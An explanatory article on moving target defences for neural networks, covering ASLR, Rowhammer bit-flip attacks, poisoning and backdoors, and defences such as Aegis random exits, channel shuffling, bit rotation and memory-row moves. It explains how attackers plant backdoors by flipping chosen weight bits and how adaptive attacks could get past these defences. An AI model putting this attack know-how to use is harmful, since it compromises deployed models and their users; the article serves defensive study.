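# Moving target defence for neural networks: random internal classifiers and randomised layers against bit flips, poisoning and other attacks

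## Moving targets in computer security, and what can be moved in a neural network

A moving target defence protects a computer system by randomly changing part of it, often repeatedly, so that what an attacker has learned about it no longer applies. The best-known example is address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads a program's code and data at new memory addresses each time the program starts. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks, the layered models behind image classifiers and chatbots. Some of these defences shuffle the stored numbers that make up a network or vary how its layers compute, while others take the network's output from a randomly chosen point partway through.

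*LLM* (2026), a paper on changing the addresses of computers in a network, dates the concept to the U.S. National Cyber Leap Year Summit of 2009, although ASLR is older. The motive was that all copies of a program look alike inside, so an attacker can study one copy and then use the same attack on millions of others. Defenders can vary many things to prevent this. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) lists network addresses, ports, services, operating systems and network topologies, and treats the design of a defence as a choice of what to change, how and when.

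Some authors apply the term "moving target defence" to any system that is diverse or unpredictable. Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, reserve it for techniques that "periodically alter one or more system properties". Their definition includes ASLR, because the program's memory layout changes each time it starts, but excludes running two different variants of a program side by side and comparing their behaviour, because neither variant changes.

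### How address space layout randomisation works

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight) credits PaX, a Linux security project, with the first implementation of the technique in 2000. The Linux kernel adopted part of it in 2005, and Windows Vista followed in 2007.

The PaX design document divides a program's memory into three areas. The first holds the program's code and data, followed by the heap, from which the program takes extra memory as it runs. The second holds shared libraries (collections of ready-made functions) and other files the program has mapped into memory. The third is the stack, where running functions keep their working data and the addresses they will return to. When the program starts, the operating system draws a random number for each area and shifts the whole area by that amount, so everything inside it keeps its relative position.

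The shift matters because many attacks exploit a bug to overwrite an address that the program is about to use. For example, an attacker might send more text than a program has reserved space for, so that the excess overwrites a return address on the stack with the address of a useful library function. ASLR forces the attacker to guess that function's address, which they could otherwise read from their own copy of the software. On 32-bit Intel machines, PaX varied 16 bits of the library addresses, so each guess had a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. A wrong guess sends the processor to a place that holds no code, or the wrong code, and the program will most likely crash. PaX counted the crash as a benefit because the operating system can notice it and react.

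*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) showed that 16 random bits were too few. The researchers attacked the Apache web server, to which they had added a known type of bug. After each crash, Apache starts a new child process with the same memory layout as the old one, so they could keep guessing. They aimed each guess at a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess closed the connection at once, while a right one kept it open for 16 seconds. The attack took control of the server after 216 seconds on average. Later 64-bit systems have room for more random bits. Hobson and colleagues give 28 for the library area on Linux, 22 for the stack and 13 for the heap.

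Shacham and colleagues needed to find only one address, because every other function in the library lay at a known distance from it. Finer-grained schemes remove this shortcut by placing each library separately, or by reordering individual variables and putting random gaps between them. The second method requires a deeper analysis of the program.

Finer shuffling does not help if the program leaks its layout. In an information leak, a bug makes the program output part of its own memory, which may include an address. For example, some standard copying functions can leave out the marker that ends a piece of text, so a program that later prints the text also prints the data that follows it in memory. Ordinary ASLR sets the layout only when the program starts, so a leaked address stays valid until the program stops.

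The remedy is to shuffle again while the program runs. PaX had ruled this out because some of the information needed to relocate a program is lost after loading, but a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory later managed it with a system called TASR. According to MIT News' *Foiling cyberattackers with rerandomization*, TASR acts whenever the program has sent output and then takes in new input. It pauses the program, moves the code, corrects every stored address and lets the program continue, which adds about 2.1% to the running time. Any address that leaked with the output is out of date before the attacker can use it. Shuffling again helps much less against plain guessing, where it at most doubles the expected number of attempts. TASR also has limited relevance to neural networks because it moves only code, leaving the stack and heap in place, and a network's weights are data.

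Hobson and colleagues sort the weaknesses of moving target defences under three headings:

- **Coverage.** The part of the system that stays still must not be enough for an attack, and it must reveal nothing about the part that moves. If D is the moving part and S the static part, their mutual information I(D;S) has to be zero.
- **Unpredictability.** The moving part must have so many possible states that guessing is hopeless.
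- **Timeliness.** The move must come after the attacker's last chance to observe the system and before the attack that uses the observation.

They argue that none of these means much without a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker can see and do. A defence that moves 80% of a system is useless if the attacker needs only the other 20%.

### A neural network as a set of stored numbers

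A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. It works in layers. In the notation of Hong (2021), in *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective*, a layer computes

g(w · a + b)

where a is the list of numbers coming from the previous layer (for the first layer, the input itself), w is the layer's weights and b its biases. The function g is a simple non-linear step. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer produces one score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

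Training sets the weights and biases. The training program runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error, over many rounds. During inference, when the trained network is in use, the numbers normally stay fixed. There are often millions of them, stored in memory, and the network uses the same ones for every input.

Networks usually store these numbers in 32-bit floating-point form, where some bits hold the digits and others the exponent, as in scientific notation. Hong gives the example of 0.15625, or 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping the 16th of the 23 digit bits changes the number only in the sixth decimal place, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, which has 38 digits before the decimal point.

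Quantisation replaces most of these numbers with small integers, commonly of 8 bits, to save memory and energy. As Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, set out, a stored integer z represents the real value

s(z − z₀)

where s is a scale shared by a group of weights and z₀ is the integer that represents zero. Take a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0. The integer 5, in binary 00000101, then represents a weight of 0.05. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4, or 0.04. Flipping the highest bit, which carries the sign, gives −123, or −1.23. In general, flipping bit k moves the value by s × 2ᵏ, so no flip in an 8-bit weight can move it by more than 128 times the scale.

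That ceiling makes quantised networks more resistant to bit flips than floating-point ones, but it does not cover the biases. Common software keeps these at 32 bits, because rounding them would shift every output they contribute to. Biases are a tiny share of the stored numbers, but a flip in one of their high bits can do far more damage than any flip in an 8-bit weight.

### Three attacks and when they strike

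In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds crafted examples to the training data or tampers with the training process so that the finished network misbehaves. Hong separates indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors only on particular inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. For example, a network might read road signs correctly unless they bear a particular sticker. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger.

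Bit-flip attacks happen after training, while the network is in memory. They usually use Rowhammer, which exploits a physical weakness of DRAM, the standard main memory of computers. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, arranges the cells in rows and refreshes the charges at intervals. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. An attacker's program running on the same machine as the victim can therefore alter memory that it has no permission to write to.

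Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from one memory module to the next. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) therefore first hammered their own memory to map its weak cells. They then searched the network for damaging bits that those cells could flip, and got the operating system to place the parts of the network containing those bits on the weak cells. Finally, they hammered the neighbouring rows.

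The damage from bit flips depends heavily on which bits are flipped. In *Bit Flip Attack Crushing Neural Network With Progressive Bit Search* (2019), 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%. A hundred random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. The defender of a network is worse off here than one using ASLR, because a wrong guess at a program's address tends to cause a crash, which someone may notice, while a misplaced flip in a quantised weight usually has no visible effect.

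The 2019 attack was untargeted and ruined the network's accuracy in general. A targeted attack makes the network give a chosen answer to chosen inputs and leaves the rest of its behaviour intact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, distinguish two versions, one that makes the network misclassify a specific input and one that installs a backdoor. An attacker can therefore install a backdoor without poisoning the training. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that plants one in a running network by flipping a single bit.

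Manipulated inputs, also called adversarial examples, cause errors when the network is used and do not alter the stored network. The attacker makes small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that cause the network to give a wrong answer. The standard method repeatedly computes which small change would increase the network's error most, applies it and keeps the total change within a set limit. An attacker without access to the network can prepare the input on a substitute network, because inputs that fool one network often fool another.

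These attackers rely on different knowledge. The bit flipper must know where a number is stored and what it does, while the person manipulating inputs must know, at least roughly, how the network's answers respond to changes in the input. A poisoner may need to know almost nothing about the machine that will run the network. A moving target defence can help only if it invalidates knowledge that the attacker actually uses.

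### What can move

A neural network offers four main places to introduce movement.

| What moves | Example | Can the answer to the same input change? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are stored | Keep them in a shuffled order and undo the shuffle on reading | No |
| How the layers compute | Reorder the neurons in a layer and adjust the next layer to match | No |
| How the layers compute | Add random noise to the weights | Yes |
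| Which exit answers | Attach small classifiers to hidden layers and let chance decide which may answer | Yes |
| Which whole model answers | Train several networks and pick one at random for each input | Yes |

The last column marks the most important division among these defences, which is whether they can change the network's outputs. *Function-preserving* randomisation changes how or where a network is stored or computed and leaves every output the same. For example, a defence can swap two neurons in a layer by swapping their rows of weights and their biases, then swapping the corresponding columns of weights in the next layer. The next layer adds up the same products in a different order, so the result is the same apart from possible rounding differences. *Function-changing* randomisation can alter the output for the same input. Random exits are an example, because a classifier attached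 halfway through a network will sometimes disagree with the final layer.

Evans and colleagues make a similar distinction for ordinary software. Low-level techniques such as ASLR alter only what the programming language leaves undefined, such as where a variable sits in memory. This stops attacks that rely on memory bugs, because they depend on those undefined details, but not attacks on the program's higher-level logic.

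The same reasoning sets a firm limit on function-preserving randomisation in neural networks. Every shuffled version computes the same function, so a manipulated image that fools one version fools them all. A backdoor learned in training also survives, because it is part of that function. Function-preserving randomisation can still hinder bit-flip attacks, because the versions agree only while the network is intact, and a flip at a given place in memory changes a different weight in each version.

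Function-changing randomisation could in principle hinder all three attacks, but it may reduce accuracy and give different answers to the same input. Its value also depends on how differently the alternatives fail. Choosing at random among five exits achieves little if the same trigger works on all five. The fair test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the defence except its random draws. Wang and colleagues make this assumption for their own defence.

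### Why ordinary ASLR does not hide a model

Operating systems already randomise the memory addresses of a program that runs a neural network, but this gives the weights little protection against Rowhammer. Computers manage memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and address space layout randomisation (ASLR) shifts a file in memory by whole pages. The weight at byte 10,000 of a model file is therefore 1,808 bytes into the file's third page, wherever the file ends up.

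Yao and colleagues relied on this regularity. They assumed an attacker who knows the weights, which is realistic for the many services built on publicly available models, and who can open the weight file in read-only mode. Such an attacker can work out from the file alone, without knowing the randomised address, which page holds the target bit and where in the page it is. The attacker then has to get that page into a piece of physical memory with a weak cell at the same position. Linux makes this easier because it reuses recently freed memory first, so the attacker can release the chosen piece of memory and immediately load the page.

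Keeping the file secret removes some of this knowledge, but the order in which a program loads its model can still reveal the weights' positions. In the PyTorch set-up that Abumandour and colleagues attacked, the tensors (the blocks of numbers that hold weights and biases) received memory in an order that depended only on their shapes and types. An attacker who knew the network's architecture could load a dummy model with random weights and observe when each block received its memory, and the attack succeeded with ASLR switched on. In the terms of Hobson and colleagues, this is a failure of coverage, because the addresses move but the loading order stays fixed and reveals enough about them. To hide an individual weight, a defence would have to change its position within the file or the way the network uses the number stored there.

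## How internal classifiers with random exits work

A defence based on random exits leaves every weight in its usual place in memory. For each input, it randomly chooses which exits may produce the output, so an attacker who has damaged part of the network cannot know whether the next output will depend on that part. The main example is Aegis, by Wang and colleagues, which builds on an earlier design meant to save computation.

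### The shallow-deep network

Image classifiers often have enough information to answer correctly well before their last layer. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) called this overthinking in *Shallow-Deep Networks*. One network they tested was VGG-16, a standard image classifier, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. An internal classifier placed about 15% of the way through the network's computation labelled 24% of the test images correctly. Running the remaining layers on such an image wastes time and can replace a correct label with a wrong one. For one photograph of a banana, the first internal classifier relied on the overall shape and gave the right label, while the final layer relied on finer details, such as the exposed tip of the fruit, and gave the label "ice cream".

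A shallow-deep network is an ordinary network with internal classifiers added. Each one takes the output of a hidden layer and computes its own score for every label. Because that output can be large, the classifier first shrinks it by pooling, which replaces each patch of neighbouring values with a single value based on their average and maximum. A dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, then produces the scores. Kaya and colleagues attached six internal classifiers, at the layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the network's total computation. Including the final layer, the network had seven exits.

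Internal classifiers can be trained in two ways. The first, which takes less computation, freezes the original weights and trains only those of the new classifiers, so the final layer gives exactly the same answers as before. The internal classifiers are then relatively weak, because the original training optimised the hidden layers only for the final layer. The second trains the whole network and the internal classifiers together from scratch, minimising a weighted sum of the errors at all exits. On Tiny ImageNet, the best internal classifier in VGG-16 reached an accuracy of 59.3% with frozen weights and 63.1% with joint training, compared with 58.6% for the original network.

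To decide where to stop, each exit converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest of these is its confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual rule, under which the network stops at the first exit m where

max_k f_k^m(x) > τ

Here f_k^m(x) is the probability that exit m assigns to label k for input x, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Raising τ sends more images to the deeper layers, which takes more computation. If no exit passes the threshold, Kaya and colleagues' network outputs the prediction of its most confident exit.

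The rule depends on accurate confidence figures. *SQUAD* (2026) notes that confidence thresholds are often unreliable because the exits are poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence does not match how often they are right.

Early exits also work only if hidden layers already contain a usable answer, which is less likely in many newer language models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a model an ideally informed exit rule could skip on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while losing at most about five percentage points of accuracy. The rule could skip 4.69% of Llama 2 7B and 0.18% of the newer Llama 3 8B, although it could skip 7.26% of OpenAI's recent OSS-20B. Wang and colleagues tested Aegis only on image classifiers, and the defence may not carry over easily to language models.

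### The exit rule in Aegis

A fixed exit rule is predictable. An attacker with a copy of the network can run images through it, see where most of them exit, and aim the bit flips there. In a shallow-deep version of VGG-16, Wang and colleagues found that 78% of images exited in the last five layers. Aegis therefore chooses exits at random.

Each internal classifier in Aegis has one convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of the layer's output, and one dense layer. Aegis uses more of these classifiers than the original shallow-deep network. Abumandour and colleagues applied it to ResNet-18 with one classifier on each of the network's eight blocks of layers, giving nine exits including the final layer.

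The original weights again stay frozen during training, so a user can add the defence to a finished network. Wang and colleagues therefore call it "non-intrusive". However, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), two of whom also worked on Aegis, later listed it in *ObfusBFA* among the defences that require significant changes to a network's parameters or design. They consider such changes difficult for networks already in service.

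For each input, Aegis follows these steps:

1. Draw q exits at random from the full set, which includes the final layer.
2. Run the network and check the drawn exits in order of depth, ignoring all others.
3. Stop at the first drawn exit whose confidence exceeds τ and give its answer.
4. If no drawn exit passes, give the answer of the last one, meaning the deepest.

In the fourth step, Aegis uses the deepest drawn exit even if an earlier one was more confident, whereas the shallow-deep network falls back on its most confident exit.

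The number q sets a trade-off between unpredictable exits and confident answers. With q = 1, the draw alone would decide the exit, which would be as unpredictable as possible, but many answers would come from classifiers that were not confident. With q equal to the total number of exits, nothing would be random and the first confident exit would always answer. Wang and colleagues chose q and τ for each network using training images and no attacks, aiming to spread images evenly across the exits and keep accuracy high. Their settings were as follows.

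| Image set | ResNet-32 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | q = 3, τ = 0.95 | q = 3, τ = 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | q = 5, τ = 0.90 | q = 3, τ = 0.80 |
| STL-10 (10 categories) | q = 5, τ = 0.95 | q = 3, τ = 0.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | q = 3, τ = 0.90 | q = 4, τ = 0.95 |

Poor settings can undo the defence. Wang and colleagues give the example of q = 8 with a threshold of 0.7, where most images exit in the early layers. Accuracy then falls considerably, and the attacker again has a few commonly used exits to target. Even with well-chosen settings, how evenly the exits are spread depends on the images. *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that exits shifted towards the early layers on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits.

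### One photograph and two draws

Suppose a network has nine exits, the ninth being its final layer, and uses q = 3 and τ = 0.95. It receives a photograph of a cat. The table shows the answer each exit would give, with invented confidences.

| Exit | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.41 |
| 2 | dog | 0.55 |
| 3 | dog | 0.60 |
| 4 | cat | 0.85 |
| 5 | cat | 0.96 |
| 6 | cat | 0.97 |
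| 7 | cat | 0.98 |
| 8 | cat | 0.99 |
| 9 | cat | 0.99 |

A shallow-deep network with the same threshold would stop at exit 5 every time. Aegis might draw exits 2, 6 and 8. The confidence at exit 2 is below the threshold, so the computation continues to exit 6, which passes and outputs "cat". The layers beyond exit 6 do not run. When the same photograph arrives again, Aegis might draw exits 1, 3 and 4. None of them passes, so exit 4 outputs "cat" with a confidence of only 0.85.

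There are 84 ways to draw three exits out of nine. One of them, exits 1, 2 and 3, produces the wrong answer "dog". So even when nobody attacks the network, the randomness can occasionally give an image a worse answer than the full network would have.

The same example shows that random exits can be slightly worse than fixed ones against an attacker who ignores the defence, but much better against one who has studied it. If an attacker has corrupted only exit 9, that exit classifies the photograph in 6 of the 84 draws, those that combine it with two of the first four exits. The fixed rule always stops at exit 5, so it never reaches the damage. But an attacker who knows the fixed rule would corrupt exit 5 and succeed every time. Under Aegis, exit 5 classifies the photograph only when the draw includes it, which happens in 28 of the 84 draws, or one in three.

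### Training the internal classifiers on simulated damage

Even with random exits, a flipped bit in a hidden layer changes that layer's output, and the change can spread to every later exit. Aegis tries to limit the effect by training the internal classifiers on the output of a damaged network.

The defender first makes a copy of the network and looks for its most sensitive bits. The search measures L, the error of the final layer on ordinary training images, and computes its gradient for every stored bit. A gradient is the rate at which the error changes as a number changes. The method comes from Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, whose search produced the 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18. Since flipping bit k moves an 8-bit weight w with scale s by s × 2ᵏ, the gradient for any bit bₖ below the sign bit is

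∂L/∂bₖ = s × 2ᵏ × ∂L/∂w

For the sign bit, −128 replaces 2ᵏ. The bits with the largest gradients are therefore usually high bits in weights that strongly affect the error. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 should raise the error if its gradient is positive, and changing it from 1 to 0 should raise the error if its gradient is negative. Rakin and colleagues don't flip a bit when doing so would lower the error.

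Wang and colleagues rank all the bits by the absolute size of their gradients and flip the top k in the copy. Each round of flips changes the importance of the remaining bits, so they recalculate the gradients before choosing the next k. They repeat this for a set number of rounds.

Every training image then goes through both the intact network and the damaged copy. The internal classifier at layer i receives that layer's output from the intact network, Fᵢ(x), and from the copy, F̂ᵢ(x), each with the correct label. According to Saragih and colleagues, training minimises the sum of the two errors. The intact output preserves accuracy in normal use, while the damaged output trains the classifier to answer correctly despite the flips. This training changes only the internal classifiers, so it does not make the final layer more resistant to flips.

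Wang and colleagues distinguish this from adversarial training, the common defence against manipulated inputs, which trains a network on altered images. Their method uses ordinary images but damages the network. They assume that the defender does not know which attack to expect, and they justify using gradients on the grounds that the existing attacks they studied also use them to choose bits. However, an attacker who chooses bits in another way may cause damage that the classifiers were not trained to handle.

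### The security argument for three attackers

Wang and colleagues argue their case against three increasingly capable attackers, all of whom want a targeted effect.

The weakest attacker flips bits only in the final layer. *TBT* (2019) describes such an attack, which installs a backdoor. It identifies the neurons most closely linked to the target label, designs a trigger that drives them to large values and then flips a few bits in the final layer's weights. On ResNet-18, 84 flips out of 88 million bits were enough to send 92% of CIFAR-10 test images to the target label when they carried the trigger. Wang and colleagues write the quantity that the attacker minimises as

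CE(F_final(x), l) + CE(F_final(x + Δ), t)

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. The first term keeps an ordinary image x at its true label l. The second sends the same image with the trigger Δ to the target label t. Both terms involve only the final layer's output, F_final. The internal classifiers take their input from earlier layers and have their own weights, so the flips cannot affect them. The same reasoning applies to TA-LBF, an attack that also works on the final layer but changes the answer for one chosen image and needs no trigger. Fixed early exits are enough to block most of the effect of both attacks, provided that most images leave before the final layer.

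A stronger attacker can flip bits in any layer. ProFlip, another backdoor attack, searches the whole network for the weights that most help the trigger. It optimises only for the final layer's answer, so its flips may have little effect on the answers at earlier exits. An exit before the damaged layer is unaffected. But if the damage is in an early layer, fixed exits offer little protection, because most images pass through that layer before they leave. For this case, Wang and colleagues rely on the random draw, which sometimes selects an exit before the damaged layer, and on the special training of the classifiers after it.

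The strongest attacker mounts an adaptive attack and includes every internal classifier in the search. For TBT, this means adding two terms for each internal classifier Cᵢ:

CE(Cᵢ(x), l) + CE(Cᵢ(x + Δ), t)

The attacker must now alter the last layer of every exit. If the original attack changes w_b weights, the adapted version changes n × w_b weights for n exits. Wang and colleagues set w_b to 10, so a network with nine exits would require changing 90 weights and hence at least 90 bit flips, while their main tests allowed 50.

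This calculation assumes the attacker wants to control every exit. An attacker who accepts partial success needs to corrupt only some of them. If images left evenly across nine exits, an attacker who controlled three would control about a third of the answers. The defence raises the number of flips needed for each increase in the success rate, but it does not set a minimum number below which the attack fails entirely.

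The argument that the defence resists an adapted ProFlip depends on where the best weight to attack lies. Wang and colleagues ran the attack 100 times on VGG-16 with different sample images and found that the chosen weight could fall in different layers. If it belongs to an internal classifier, only that exit suffers. If it belongs to a hidden layer, the exits before it are unaffected and those after it have had the special training. However, almost every exit depends on the first layers. Wang and colleagues tested a version of ProFlip restricted to the first three layers and reported that it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, which would make the attack easier to notice.

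### Conditions for the defence to work

The argument holds only if the random draws stay secret. Wang and colleagues assume a perfect source of random numbers that the attacker can neither read nor predict. A network's response time can reveal which exit it used, as *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) discusses for ordinary multi-exit networks. In Aegis, this doesn't help an attacker predict the next exit, because every input gets a new draw. But the flipped bits stay in memory between inputs, so an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may only have to wait for a favourable draw.

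The defence also relies on a limit to the number of bits an attacker can flip. Wang and colleagues aim to make attacks harder, and accept that someone who can flip enough bits will defeat any defence of this kind. They consider 50 flips a generous allowance, since a single flip takes tens or even hundreds of seconds and Yao and colleagues assumed a maximum of 24. Wang and colleagues add in their conference slides that the attacker cannot flip bits at arbitrary locations. The defence would offer less protection if attackers found faster ways to flip bits or attacks that needed fewer flips.

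Finally, the damage has to miss many of the exits, because the draw can avoid a fault only if some exits are free of it. Each exit depends on every layer before it, so a fault in an early layer can affect most of them. In ResNet-18, most targets of the attack by Abumandour and colleagues lie in the first few layers, whose output feeds at least eight of the nine exits, so nearly all the exits fail together. The exit rule cannot detect such a failure, because it accepts the first sufficiently confident answer without comparing it with any other. A damaged exit that is confidently wrong will therefore end the computation, even if a later exit in the same draw would have been right.

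## How layers and the placement of weights are randomised

Random exits cannot route an input around damage in the first layers. Another family of defences is designed to make attackers miss their targets. Some of these defences preserve the network's function, and most of those rearrange the stored weights so that a bit flip aimed at an important weight hits a less important one. Others change the function by adding randomness to the calculation, mainly to make manipulated inputs less effective.

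### Reordering neurons without changing the output

For example, a layer might have two neurons, A and B, and receive the input x = (3, 1). Neuron A has the weights 1 and 2, so it computes 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Neuron B has the weights 2 and −4, so it computes 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2. Both values are positive, so ReLU does not change them. The next layer has a single neuron, which multiplies A's value by 4 and B's by −3 and outputs 20 − 6 = 14.

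Now suppose the defender stores B before A. The first layer produces 2 and 5 instead of 5 and 2. If the defender also swaps the next layer's two weights, that layer computes −3 × 2 + 4 × 5, which is again 14.

The same holds for layers of any size. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weights of two successive layers, g the non-linear step between them and P a permutation matrix, which reorders a list of numbers. Then

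W₂Pᵀ g(PW₁x) = W₂ g(W₁x)

Because g acts on each neuron separately, reordering the neurons before applying g gives the same result as reordering them afterwards, so g(PW₁x) = P g(W₁x). The matrix Pᵀ then restores their original order. The defender stores PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ in place of the original weights, and reorders any biases in the first layer along with its rows.

An attacker who prepared for the original order now hits a different weight. Suppose the weights are 8-bit integers with a scale of 1, and the attacker flips the highest bit of the first weight in the second layer. In the original order, this turns 4 into −124, and the output falls from 14 to −626. After the swap, the same place in memory holds −3, which becomes 125, and the output is 270. Both results are badly wrong because this network has few weights. In a large network most weights matter little, so a misdirected flip usually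 does far less harm than one that hits its target.

A layer with 64 neurons has 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹, but an attacker who wants one particular neuron only has to find its place among 64. A single weight between two such layers is harder to find because its position depends on the order of both, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 possibilities. Shacham and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in ASLR, where an attacker needed to find only one address.

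### Shuffling channels while the network runs

In image classifiers, defenders usually shuffle channels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called channels, each recording where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Channels can be reordered in the same way as neurons.

*DeepShuffle*, by Luo, Rakin and colleagues, uses this to protect networks on shared FPGAs, chips whose circuits each customer can configure. Cloud customers using the same chip at the same time are isolated from each other but share a power supply, so a malicious customer can build a circuit that disturbs the voltage by suddenly drawing a lot of power. Doing this while the victim's weights are moving from external memory to the chip corrupts some of them.

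Deep-Dup, the attack this defence is meant to stop, needs no knowledge of the network's architecture or weights. The attacker causes disturbances at many different moments and measures how much each one increases the network's error. An evolutionary search then repeatedly varies the moments and keeps the most damaging ones. The search works because an unprotected network transfers its weights in the same order every time, so a given moment always corresponds to the same weight.

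DeepShuffle changes that order. It picks a random order for a layer's output channels, which Luo and colleagues call active shuffling, and applies the same order to the next layer's input channels, which they call passive shuffling. The program that loads the weights stores the secret order and changes only the sequence in which it reads them, without rewriting them in memory. In their tests, the order changed with every inference. A single fixed shuffle would not be enough, because the attacker could learn the new order with the same search.

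Frequent changes to the order disrupt the attacker's search at two stages. The scores for the initial moments are measured under orders that no longer apply. When the attacker later compares variations of a moment, the comparison mixes up the effects of different weights, so the search may keep a variation that looked damaging only because an important weight happened to be in transit.

A network's connections limit which channels can move independently. The first layer's input channels stay in place because they are the colours of the image, and the last layer's outputs stay in place because they correspond to the labels. Many networks also contain shortcuts that add one layer's output to a later layer's. The channels in both outputs must be in the same order, or the network would add unrelated channels together. Layers that rescale each channel hold four numbers per channel, which must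 move with the channel.

*HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of shuffle to defend against Rowhammer. The shuffling program moves the channels to new places in main memory, drawing a new order about once a second. The loader also shuffles the weights as it first reads them from disk, so the original order never appears in memory. This matters if an attacker has arranged in advance for the model to be loaded into weak memory cells.

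HammerDodger can work even if an attacker soon learns the new order of the channels. Gongye and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the weights and can locate the important bits immediately after each shuffle. The attacker must still move those bits onto weak memory cells, which takes dozens of seconds with the method of Yao and colleagues, and by then HammerDodger has shuffled the channels again. In the terms of Hobson and colleagues, the defence relies more on timeliness than on unpredictability.

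The one-second interval may be too long for an attacker who does not need to move anything. Such an attacker could gain control of the memory rows around the model, wait until a shuffle puts an important weight on a weak cell, and start hammering. The hammering has to succeed between two memory refreshes, so it takes only a fraction of a second.

Shuffling also doesn't repair damage. A flipped weight moves with its channel and stays wrong, and over time some misdirected flips will hit important weights by chance. HammerDodger therefore stores 20 test images and the intact network's scores for them. After each batch of ordinary inputs, it runs one of these images through the network and compares the new scores with the stored ones. If the average difference over the 20 images exceeds a threshold, it reloads the whole model from disk.

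### Rotating bits and shifting offsets

A channel shuffle moves whole weights, so it always replaces the highest bit of one weight with the highest bit of another. An attacker who targets only high bits will still flip high bits, but in the wrong weights.

RREC addresses this by randomly rotating the bits within a weight. In a rotation, every bit moves the same number of places, and bits that fall off one end reappear at the other. For example, rotating 00000101, the integer 5, three places to the left gives 00101000. If an attacker flips the highest stored bit and the program then undoes the rotation, the result is 00010101, or 21. At a scale of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to 0.21. Without the rotation, the same flip would have changed it to −1.23.

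After the rotation, the attacker no longer knows which stored bit carries the most value. However, the program needs to know the rotation to read the weight, so the secret rotation must stay available while the network runs. Gongye and colleagues also object to changing how weights are represented in bits because the new representation may not work with some of the specialised chips that run neural networks.

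ObfusBFA, by Yan and colleagues, covers a wider range of targets. An attacker can flip bits in the program code that runs the network, including compiled models and shared libraries, as well as in the weights. ObfusBFA inserts random dummy operations that shift the memory offsets of weights and code without affecting the network's output, so an attacker who studied another copy of the program no longer knows which bit lies at a given offset. Ordinary ASLR does not achieve this because it moves whole pages and leaves the offsets within them unchanged.

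### Moving the memory rows

*DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) moves data at a lower level, inside the memory chip. The paper assumes that Rowhammer needs 4,800 activations of a row between two refreshes in LPDDR4, a common type of mobile memory. The memory controller moves the rows that hold important weights before the attacker can reach this threshold.

Each move uses one spare row and takes four steps:

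1. Choose a random row and copy it to the spare row.
2. Copy the important row to the random row's place.
3. Copy the spare row to the important row's former place.
4. Copy the other row next to the hammered one to the spare row.

The first three steps swap the important row with the random one. The fourth partly protects the less important row on the other side of the hammered row. Each copy stays inside the chip and takes less than 100 nanoseconds.

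Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows where the important row has moved and follows it. The defence still works because copying a row also restores its electric charge. The attacker has to restart the count from zero beside the new location, and the controller will move the row again before the count reaches the threshold. The rows move at random, but the protection comes from refreshing them in time, not from hiding them.

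Earlier schemes moved the hammered row instead. An attacker who knows the memory layout can get around this by hammering whichever row is now next to the target.

The controller can make only a limited number of moves before the threshold, so the defender has to choose which rows to protect. Zhou and colleagues run the attacker's search on a copy of the network. Once the search has found enough bits to ruin the copy, they record those bits, restore the copy and search again, skipping the recorded bits. Each round adds bits to the protected set. They calculate that the design can handle about 7,000 targeted bits if the threshold is 1,000 activations and about 55,000 if it is 8,000. An attacker may still do damage by flipping important bits that the search missed.

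### A rotation that does not move

Some function-preserving changes are not moving target defences. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) protects language models with rotations that are computed in advance rather than drawn at random. These rotations act on vectors, while RREC's act on the bits of a single weight.

The method addresses a weakness in layers, which is that a flipped weight changes the output more when it multiplies a larger input. If a weight changes by ΔW, the layer's output changes by x × ΔW, where x is the input that the weight multiplies. A few inputs in language models are much larger than the rest. In OPT-125M, a small language model, Liu and Chen found one with a magnitude of about 6, while its neighbours mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The single-bit flips that they identified as causes of catastrophic failure all affected weights that multiply this input.

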